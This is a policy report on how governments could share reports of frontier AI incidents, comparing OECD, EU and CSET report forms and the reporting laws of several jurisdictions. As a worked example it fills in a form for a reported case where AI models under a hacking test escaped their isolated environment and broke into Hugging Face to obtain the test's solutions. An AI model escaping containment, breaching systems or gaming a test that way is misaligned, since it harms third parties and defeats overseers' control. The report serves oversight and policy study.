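The European Commission published its own template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU's legal class for the most capable models. Its fields follow the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. act legal lists nine items that a report must contain, as far as the developer knows them:

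1. the start and end dates, or the best estimates
2. the harm, and the victims or the affected group
3. the chain of events that led to the incident
4. the model involved
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement
6. what the developer has done or intends to do
7. what the developer recommends that the authorities do
8. a root-cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around
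9. related patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses

The first seven belong in the initial report, and a developer has to note any of the information it lacks. act legal would also expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, since the EU requires reports in stages.

This list suits frontier models better than the OECD's. It covers the model and the dates by default, and item 7 is a good idea that the OECD's form lacks. Its main weakness for a sharing channel is that safeguards appear only in the root-cause analysis, so other governments might wait weeks to learn that a common type of safeguard had failed. The list also has no separate item for the country.

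The template is for developers, so a victim would have no use for it. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the code instead expects developers to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them. That would not have helped Hugging Face in July, because the company did not know which developer to contact.

CSET's proposal, *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), is the broadest of the three. It compares AI incident databases with reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity, then sets out nine components for mandatory reports in the United States. The first component records whether harm happened or nearly happened. The proposal would require reports of near misses but leave other hazards to voluntary reporting, because including every risk could overwhelm the system.

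They borrow the OECD's types of harm but break severity into seven factors: how acute the harm was, how long it lasted, how often it occurred, how many people it exposed, whether it fell mainly on one group, whether it can be remedied, and whether those affected could have opted out. They leave the design of a severity scale to later work. They also want developers to attach documents describing the system, the model and its training data, since existing databases contain little technical detail. They include the safeguards and policies in place before the incident, which would help authorities find gaps.

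The documents to be attached may not exist yet for a prototype inside a laboratory, and those that do exist may contain trade secrets that would slow down sharing. A national authority could collect the documents without passing them on.

| Fact | OECD form | EU list | CSET's components |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | First known date, optional | Start and end dates | Start and end dates, if applicable |
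| Where | Country, optional | No separate item | City, state and country |
| Which model | Name and version, optional | Required | Documents on system, model and data |
| Who was harmed | Optional | Required | Details of those affected, if available |
| Cause | Six kinds of link, mandatory | Chain of events, then root-cause analysis | Technical and other factors |
| Safeguards | No field | In the root-cause analysis | Those in place beforehand |
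| Near misses | Under the hazard grades | As patterns from monitoring | A separate type of event |
| Response | Optional | Required, with advice to authorities | Included |

### Filling in the form for the Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face could have answered all seven mandatory questions. It could have described the intrusion, cited its own public statement and given an initial assessment of the harm. It would have left the fields for the system and the developer blank, but its report would still have been complete under the OECD's rules.

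OpenAI could have filed the version below on 28 July. Most of the answers come from OpenAI's public updates, and the start date comes from Forlini's (2026) timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Asterisks mark the mandatory fields.

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Title* | OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face |
| 2. Description* | During a test of hacking skills, models got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions |
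| 3. Link to the AI system* | Direct cause; possibly human error (inadequate monitoring) |
| 4. Submitter* | OpenAI, as the developer |
| 5. First known date | 9 July 2026 |
| 6. Country | United States; others if affected servers or accounts were elsewhere |
| 7. Supporting material* | OpenAI's public updates; Hugging Face's technical timeline |
| 8. System and version | GPT-5.6 Sol; an unnamed internal prototype; possibly others |
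| 9. Developer or deployer | OpenAI |
| 10. Severity* | Incident; serious hazard |
| 11. Type of harm* | Economic or property |
| 12. Amount of harm | One company's platform, and four accounts on four other services; losses unknown |
| 13. Wrongful or unintended use | Not ticked: OpenAI was using the models for a planned test |
| 14. Affected groups | Business |
| 15. Human rights | Not ticked |
| 16. AI principles | Safety; robustness; digital security |
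| 17. Industry | Information and communication |
| 18. Business function | Research and development; information security |
| 19. Critical infrastructure | Not ticked |
| 20. Breadth of deployment | Pilot project (the closest option) |
| 21. Training data | Unknown |
| 22. Role of the model | Ticked: the models pursued a narrow test goal to extreme lengths |
| 23. Usage rights | Restricted access, for the prototype |
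| 24. Several AI systems | Ticked: a combination of models |
| 25. Task | Planning; other (finding and exploiting software flaws) |
| 26. Autonomy | High, with no human in the loop |
| 27. Actions taken | Shut off and encrypted the prototype; tightened controls; reported the software flaw to its vendor |
| 28. Steps to reproduce | Withheld for security |
| 29. Additional information | Review continues |

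The form works better than one would expect from its origins. A reader in another country would learn from it who did what to whom, and that no human was directing the agents.

Field 20 is the worst fit. It allows only one answer for both models, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public that same month and never intended to release the prototype. Choosing "pilot project" would leave out the public release, and choosing "widespread deployment" would suggest that the breach happened in everyday use. A reader can learn only from the description that it happened in testing, because neither option means that.

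The form has no field for whether the danger is over. Field 27 shows that OpenAI had shut off one model, but not whether any agent was still active or whether investigators had found every affected account. On 28 July OpenAI was still finding accounts that its models had entered, including a few from other tests.

The form also has no dedicated field for safeguards. An official cannot grade the breach by its failed safeguards without knowing, for example, that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the filters it uses in public products. The official would learn such facts only if OpenAI chose to put them in an open-text field.

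### Five fields to add

A form for frontier AI incidents should stay close to the OECD's, because governments would have to negotiate every new field and developers would have to fill it in during a crisis. Five additions would cover the gaps in the OECD's form.

The **type of event** field would use the short list of event types from the common classification. Without this field, the Hugging Face breach would look much like any other case of property damage. Officials could also use it to sort reports on the first day.

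**Stage of the model.** The options would be development or testing, internal use, limited release, public release and unknown, with a separate answer for each model involved. If the only model involved is a prototype on one company's servers, other governments mainly need to know whether its agents are still running outside the company's control. If the public can use the model, each government also has to consider the risk to its own hospitals and companies. Internal use needs its own option because developers use agents for their own work long before releasing them, and never release some of them.

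**Containment.** The submitter would choose "ongoing", "contained" or "unknown" and add the time of the last known activity. That time would also serve as the end date, which the OECD's form lacks. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have answered that it had contained the intrusion on its own systems but did not know whether the agents were active elsewhere. That answer would have justified an immediate warning to other companies, even without the developer's name.

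**Safeguards.** For each broad kind of safeguard, such as isolation, refusals, monitoring and access controls, the submitter would mark whether it worked, failed or was off on purpose. The last option matters because if someone switched a safeguard off for a test, the incident is little evidence of how well it works in a public product. The EU and CSET both include safeguards, so this should not be controversial. The categories should stay broad, since details of how an agent got past a safeguard could help someone repeat the attack.

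**Report status and incident number.** Each report would carry a status (initial, update, final or withdrawn) and a number shared by all reports on the same incident. OpenAI's form of 28 July would have needed an update within a month because the accepted explanation of the agents' behaviour changed. Without a shared number, another government might file the update as a second incident.

With these additions the form would have 34 fields, 16 of them mandatory if date, country, system and developer also become mandatory. Most of the 16 take only a tick or a few words, and submitters could enter "unknown" wherever they cannot yet tell.

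Some other candidates don't need their own fields. Only the authority that enforces legal deadlines needs to know when a developer became aware of an incident. The developer's advice to authorities, item 7 on the EU's list, fits under "additional information". CSET's ethical impact assessment would come too late for an alert, since Dixon and Frase class it as information that becomes available only after the incident.

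### The OECD's monitor as a test bed

The OECD planned to try out its form on the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, its public website for tracking AI incidents. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the site works. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor takes the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

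The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the majority decides. If two of the three articles on an "incident" describe only a hazard, the label changes to "hazard". The system then picks three articles by the popularity of their outlets, and another model uses them to write the title, the summary and details such as the country and type of harm. Finally, the system compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones already on the site, and a model decides whether they belong together.

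About ten incidents or hazards a day remain, although the same page gives an average of 30. In February 2026, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said that the monthly average had risen from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025. The 2025 average is just under 11 a day, which fits the lower figure. News coverage and changes in method affect these counts, so the rise does not show that AI incidents became three and a half times as common.

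The Hugging Face breach shows how the method handles a developing story. At least ten entries, dated from 20 July to 27 August 2026, cover it. The earliest, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is dated four days after the company's announcement. Later summaries contain errors. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the hack to 22 July, nine days after it ended. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) reports break-ins at other companies but also states that no agents left OpenAI's network. OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to a new mode of OpenAI's coding product.

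Much of the duplication probably occurs because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as separate events. Serious incidents at frontier developers take weeks to come out, so they are especially likely to be split across several events. The AI Incident Database, where human editors review the cases, has a single record of the breach, with a timeline that runs to 25 September. A shared incident number would let an automatic system keep a single record too.

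A bigger problem is that journalists can report on events inside a laboratory only after someone has announced, leaked or noticed them. The spring's events at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were not yet public in June, so the monitor could not collect them. Near misses are even less likely to appear, because they often have no victim to complain. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably covers only a subset of incidents and hazards. That subset may be large for deepfakes or chatbots, which harm people in public view, but for frontier models in testing it consists mostly of what companies decide to disclose.

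Reports from companies and the public were supposed to fill the gap. The OECD's 2025 paper envisaged "open submissions", which would let anyone report an incident to the monitor on the new form. In September 2025 the monitor's methodology page still listed the process as under development. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published in February 2026, relies on news reports alone, as do the entries on the Hugging Face breach. The OECD has not announced that open submissions have begun.

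No government is known to have adopted the form either, as of early December 2026. Cormann promoted it in February without naming a country that used it. The EU has come closest. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, the European Commission (2025) wrote that it aims for its incident monitoring to match the OECD's framework "wherever possible". But that guidance does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the template for those models follows the EU's own code.

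The form therefore still needs its first real test. The monitor is a poor place for it because news articles rarely contain the facts that the five new fields would record. National authorities could run a better test with reports they already hold. The European Commission, for example, has OpenAI's report on the German wiki. Two officials could independently transfer such a report to the new form, then compare their answers. Singapore's proposed pilot would be a natural place to do this, and it would need only a few willing governments.

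## What each jurisdiction obliges developers to report

An authority can share only the reports it receives, which depend on its own jurisdiction's law. The EU and California already require frontier developers to report some incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Other jurisdictions either have no reporting duties or have duties that concern something other than frontier safety, such as illegal content or network failures.

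### The European Union

The AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 73 covers high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Both rely on the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3, which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
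- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One of these must have happened, so a near miss is not a serious incident under the EU definition. The item on fundamental rights has no severity condition. Read literally, it could cover a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects a single applicant because of her age. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) still object, in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, that the definition leaves out many harms most people would call serious. They also point out that the two duties send reports to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody is required to combine them.

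Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay", but Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days. This duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

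The code of practice, in its Commitment 9, turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. They run from the moment the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the incident led to | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
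| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Future of Life Institute adds that signatories must keep the records for at least five years and look for incidents outside their own logs, in media reports, research papers and incident databases. That last duty is useful because outsiders noticed several of the summer's incidents before the developers did.

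The five-day tier includes the theft of weights without mentioning injury or damage, whereas the Act's definition of a serious incident in Article 3 requires harm. A cautious signatory would report a theft within five days, but a less cautious one could argue that the thief had not harmed anybody yet, so there was no serious incident to report.

The code is voluntary, so these deadlines bind only the developers that sign it. A developer that stays outside it, as Meta did in 2025, must still report incidents to the Commission, but it can argue about what "undue delay" means.

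Article 73 sets firmer deadlines. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must tell the provider and the authority if they notice a serious incident first. The national authority must then notify the Commission immediately, so EU law already provides for sharing AI incident reports across borders, but only within the EU. Member states set the penalties.

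This has little practical effect yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Once these duties apply, one event could trigger both reporting duties. If a hospital's triage tool ran on a frontier model and contributed to a death, the tool's maker would report under Article 73, and the model's developer would report to a different office under Article 55.

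### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its reporting duty applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Frontier developers must report the four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of a model's weights or other unauthorised access to them, and loss of control of a model, but these count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model's deception of its developer, outside tests designed to provoke it, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

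A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to be doing one of three things in that incident:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
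- evading the control of its developer or user

The Act's whistleblower rules define "critical safety incident" more broadly, so that a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage or loss. This definition helps decide which employees the whistleblower rules protect, but it does not change what the company must report. An employee whose job is to prevent thefts of weights that cause only property damage or loss is therefore protected, even though the employer has no duty to report such a theft. The drafters evidently considered property damage and kept it out of the reporting duty for thefts.

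A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. That authority doesn't have to be the Office of Emergency Services, so the Office might hear of the most urgent cases second-hand or two weeks later.

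The developer must file a short report that gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to name the model. A developer that later learns more may file an amended report but isn't required to, whereas in the EU the code's signatories must keep updating theirs.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the same mechanism, but the Office is required to review only the reports from developers.

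The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but only if the company is a "large" frontier developer, meaning that it and its affiliates have combined annual revenues above $500 million. A start-up that has trained a model above the Act's threshold has the same duty to report, but the Act sets no fine for ignoring it. This gap may affect few companies for now, because few small ones can afford to train at this scale, but it would cover a well-funded laboratory with no product on sale.

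Large developers also send the Office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. California may first learn about worrying behaviour in an unreleased model from these summaries, because they are due even if no incident has occurred.

The Office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. It may also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The Act has no such provision for reports a developer has already filed with the EU.

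### New York

New York's legislature replaced the original text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with the State Senate's *S. 8828*, which copies California's four kinds of incident and its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

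The biggest change from California is the deadline. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Without the second starting point, a developer could put off the deadline by prolonging its investigation. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives its name as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The office may pass reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The phrase has no geographical limit, so New York may be freer than California to send a report abroad, although the drafters probably had other American agencies in mind.

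Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large developers can be fined, in this case those with more than $500 million in revenue. The same threshold determines who has to register, but the duty to report incidents covers every frontier developer whose models are developed, deployed or operating in New York. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) incorrectly describes the whole Act as limited to companies above the threshold.

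The registration requirement has no counterpart in California's Act. Large developers have to file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and name three contacts who will answer questions from DIGIT or other government bodies. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A list of contacts who are required to respond is useful when an AI agent is operating outside its developer's control, and other states could copy the requirement cheaply.

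DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements, including information that developers would supply after an incident. It could therefore ask for more detail than the four items in the statute without a new law. Its visible work so far has been on registration, for which it opened a portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act.

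If DIGIT accepts a federal rule as equivalent, developers that rely on that rule must send New York a copy of every report when they send it to the federal government. California's Act has no such requirement. New York's version is the better model for international sharing because a developer could inform several authorities with one report.

Both states use computing power to decide which models count. Matias and Zhang object that an authority can learn little about agents from this measure, because their danger depends more on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a self-spreading program, that adapted its strategy from one device to the next. If the models behind such a worm were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations,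 nobody would have to report it in either state.

### The US federal government

No general US federal law requires frontier developers to report AI incidents, though a few sectors have their own rules. For example, the road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems since 2021. For frontier models, the Trump administration has relied on voluntary arrangements, two of which are closely related to incident reporting.

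The earlier one, an executive order of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). The order also told three agencies to form a clearinghouse with industry volunteers to find and fix software vulnerabilities (CGTN, 2026). Such a clearinghouse could pass on details of a flaw that an agent had exploited, but it would have no particular reason to record what the agent was doing there.

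The White House kept its framework for examining models private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it includes anything on incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that critics feared the secrecy would favour some companies over others. In its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), ARI was still asking the president on 9 September to publish the framework.

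Three weeks later the president and six AI companies signed the White House Accord, which is voluntary and so creates no legal duty to report incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. An auditor might ask how a company handles incidents, but the company would not have to report them to the government. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the Accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

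The Accord could still become useful if the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls include a procedure for reporting incidents to a federal agency. Those standards are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Nothing suggests that such a procedure is planned. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

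For now, then, a foreign government that wants an incident report from the United States has to hope that a state holds one.

### China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

Mengesha and colleagues write that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction other than the EU, California and New York had mandated or even encouraged AI-specific incident reporting. This is mostly right about frontier safety, but wrong about China if it is meant to cover AI incidents in general.

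China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to remove it, adjust the model and report the matter to the authorities. The provider must also report users who break the law with its service. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and similar material, require providers to report illegal or harmful content to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The Future of Life Institute, which summarises both sets of rules, describes the Interim Measures as an incident-reporting system for "information-integrity compliance" that is not directly tied to catastrophic events. A provider could have to report a chatbot that criticises the government, but would not have to report an agent that lies to its developer in a test. The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that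 develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

China's other relevant rules cover network security incidents of every kind. Under measures that took effect on 1 November 2025, network operators must report any incident graded "relatively major" or worse. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, government bodies two and everyone else four. An incident qualifies for that grade if it leaks the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The operator must also file a fuller report within 30 days of dealing with the incident. Penalties come mainly from the Cybersecurity Law.

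These measures do not single out AI, so they do not contradict Mengesha and colleagues. They could still produce some of the fastest reports of an AI incident anywhere. If an agent shut down a Chinese company's servers, the company might have to report it within hours. But it would report as the victim and might not know that an AI system was responsible. The agent's developer would have no duty to report under these measures unless its own network also had an incident. Many countries' cybersecurity laws work this way. South Korea, for example, gives online service providers 24 hours to report a hack of their systems.

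South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems above a training compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. Developers of these systems must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

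However, these developers submit an account of how they manage risk, not reports of particular events, and no deadline runs from an incident. The ministry could learn from the account that a developer has an incident team without learning about any incident. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Mengesha and colleagues are right about South Korea. It is also the country that could most easily change this, because the threshold, the responsible ministry and the developers' monitoring systems are already in place.

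Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, the government is to analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests and offer guidance, while companies are to cooperate. The Act sets no reporting deadline and no penalties. Japan does encourage voluntary reporting. It led the G7's Hiroshima Process, whose 2023 code of conduct asks developers of advanced AI to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents, including to governments.

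The United Kingdom has no AI-specific duty to report incidents. Organisations there must report personal data breaches to the data protection regulator within 72 hours, whether or not AI was involved. AISI learns about frontier models through its own tests and developers' voluntary cooperation. It is one of the bodies best able to understand an incident report, but no law ensures that it receives any.

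### The duties compared

| Regime | Who must report | Trigger | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Yes | Without undue delay | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, code of practice | Signatories | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Unclear for theft of weights; otherwise yes | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | As under Article 55 | None of its own |
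| EU, Article 73 (from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Yes | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority | Set by member states |
| California | Frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
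| New York (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | The same four kinds | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | DIGIT; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only |
| China, generative AI rules | Providers of services to the public | Illegal content or illegal use | No | No fixed number of days | Relevant authorities | Under the Cybersecurity Law and others |
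| China, network incident rules | Network operators | Incident graded "relatively major" or worse | Yes, to networks, data or services | 1, 2 or 4 hours | Internet regulator, police or sector regulator, depending on the operator | Under the Cybersecurity Law and others |
| South Korea | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | None; they report on risk management | – | – | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won |
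| US federal level, Japan, United Kingdom | No general AI-specific duty | – | – | – | – | – |

Chip Dispatch lists Illinois's SB 315 as starting in 2027. If SB 315 brings its own reporting duty, Illinois may need a row as well.

### Four differences that matter most

Requiring harm excludes more events from reporting than any other condition. The EU requires it, and California and New York require it for three of their four kinds of incident. Apart from events covered by China's content rules, the only event that clearly must be reported without harm is a model deceiving its developer, and only if the developer judges that the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Few companies will want to reach that conclusion about their own product. A near-miss field on a common form would therefore stay mostly empty unless developers filled it in voluntarily.

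The American states' laws are clearer than the EU's about testing and internal use. Their definitions include unreleased models, the laws cover a developer as soon as it begins a large enough training run, and the report must mention internal use. The only exclusion is for deception that an evaluation was meant to provoke.

The AI Act is unclear about whether developers must report incidents involving unreleased models. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A recital can guide how a court reads an article but cannot override it, so a developer could plausibly argue that it need not report an accident with an unreleased prototype to the AI Office. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the EU about the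 Hugging Face breach, but a company may report out of caution without accepting that it had to. An explicit sentence in the Commission's guidance would do more to clarify the obligation than another voluntary report.

The jurisdictions differ even more on how much harm must occur. Suppose a terrorist uses a frontier model's expert advice to make a chemical weapon that kills 20 people and injures ten. Under the EU's definition, a single death is enough. In California and New York the attack probably would not count, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Yet in both states one broken arm is enough if a model caused it while out of control. If an agent carried out a cyberattack that cost companies $900 million but hurt nobody, the EU would probably treat it as serious harm to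 property, while the two states would not require a report unless deception was involved.

The EU's list and the one that California and New York share therefore each cover events that the other leaves out. The EU's list includes smaller harms, while the states' list covers more of what happens inside developers' labs. A government that received only California's reports would miss most of what the EU collects, and one that received only the EU's reports could miss most of the incidents with unreleased models that California collects.

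The reporting periods differ in length and in what starts them. Suppose a frontier model on sale in Europe and America escapes its developer's control and causes a death, and the developer works this out on 2 March, after the danger has passed. New York's deadline would be 5 March, the EU code's 12 March and California's 17 March. It is unfortunate that California's deadline comes last, because several of the largest developers are based there and its Office of Emergency Services would be the natural first point of contact for a foreign government.

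California's 15-day deadline will matter less from January 2027. New York's law uses the same definitions as California's and covers any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, which includes nearly every model on sale to the American public. A developer that has a critical safety incident with one of these models will have to write a report for New York within 72 hours, so it would gain little by waiting another 12 days to send a copy to California.

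## Converting national reports into a common record

Governments can make reports filed under different laws comparable without amending those laws if they convert only the facts, not the legal conclusions. A factual statement such as "an agent entered another company's servers on 11 July" means the same thing in Brussels and Sacramento, unlike a legal category such as "serious incident".

### Three designs

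The simplest design is for every authority to replace its own form with a shared one, so that a report filed in California could go to Singapore unaltered. But this comes close to needing new laws. California's Act lists four things that a report must contain, so the state's Office of Emergency Services could offer developers a longer form but probably could not make them complete it. A shared form would also be slow to change, because every government would have to agree to each new field. It would have no room for questions that matter in only one place, such as whether an incident breached obligations under EU law.

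Alternatively, authorities could share a small core of fields, perhaps the 16 mandatory ones proposed above for the common report form, and add their own questions. A developer would fill in the core once and send it to every authority, then answer each authority's additional questions. Those questions could multiply until the developer is again writing a different report for each authority. Other governments also wouldn't receive the answers to them, so if only the EU asks for a root-cause analysis, New York's records won't contain one.

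A mapping table leaves every existing form as it is. For each field in the common record, it shows where to find the answer in a national report and what to enter if there isn't one:

| Common record | EU list | California and New York | What to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the event | Start date | Date of the incident | Copy the date |
| End of the event | End date | No item | "Not asked" for the two states |
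| Model | Required | No item | "Not asked" for the two states |
| Stage of the model | No separate item | Whether the incident involved internal use | "Internal use" if the answer is yes; otherwise "unknown" |
| Type of event | Within the chain of events | Within the reasons the incident qualifies | An official chooses from the agreed list |
| Safeguards | In the root-cause analysis | No item | "Pending" for the EU; "not asked" for the two states |

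Authorities could start using such a table with the reports they already hold, without extra work for developers. But a table cannot supply facts that nobody collected, so even a perfectly converted Californian report may lack the model's name. Somebody also has to revise the table whenever an authority changes its form.

Ten authorities would need 90 one-way translation tables to convert each other's forms directly, but only 20 if each translated to and from a common record. With three authorities, both methods need six tables. With four or more, the common record needs fewer.

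The core fields and the mapping table therefore work best together. Governments could agree on the core fields, map their current forms to them, and adopt the shared wording when they next revise those forms. Each converted record should link to the original report so an official with access can check the conversion.

### FIRE, the financial sector's common format

Banks and their supervisors have already faced this problem. A bank that operates in many countries may have to report the same outage to several supervisors, on different forms, while its staff are still trying to restore the service. The supervisors received reports that they could not easily compare. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) summary *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026) explains that this fragmentation made it harder for them to monitor risks to the whole financial system.

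The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published a common format in April 2025. It had spent 18 months developing the format with the industry, and it tested the result on incident data from firms, with sensitive details removed, according to the FSB (2025). The final report, FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025), defines 87 items of information. An unofficial reference site, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange*, counts them by group:

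| Group | Items | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 6 | Version of the format, language, currency |
| Reporting details | 18 | Who is reporting, who receives the report, whom to contact |
| Incident details | 22 | Identifiers, type of incident, status, dates and times |
| Impact assessment | 29 | Severity, affected parties and services, losses |
| Incident closure | 12 | Causes, lessons, remedial actions |

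Of the 87 items, 48 are essential and 39 are optional. According to the site, a bank must provide 19 essential items in the initial report, 33 in the intermediate one and all 48 only in the final one. Each authority decides which optional items to use, such as technical traces of an attack. GFMA (2024), an association of financial firms, counted 99 items in the draft, 51 of them not essential. The number of essential items therefore stayed at 48 through the consultation, and the net reduction of 12 came entirely from the optional ones.

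FIRE standardises what a report contains but leaves each authority to decide what triggers a report and when a bank must send it, which makes it a close precedent for AI. The FSB tells authorities that want full alignment not to add their own items, because these bring back the burden that FIRE is meant to reduce.

Three features of FIRE would transfer well to AI incidents. FIRE records severity twice, once in the bank's own terms (such as "Severity 2") and once on a common six-step scale from "nil" to "extreme", so readers can compare incidents without losing the original rating. It also has a reporting trigger field, where the bank states which criterion the incident met for each recipient. An AI version could show that the same event was reportable to New York as deception and not reportable to the EU at all. Finally, FIRE separates the type of incident from its cause. The FSB had found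 that many authorities listed "phishing" as a type, although phishing is a method and the resulting event might be a data breach.

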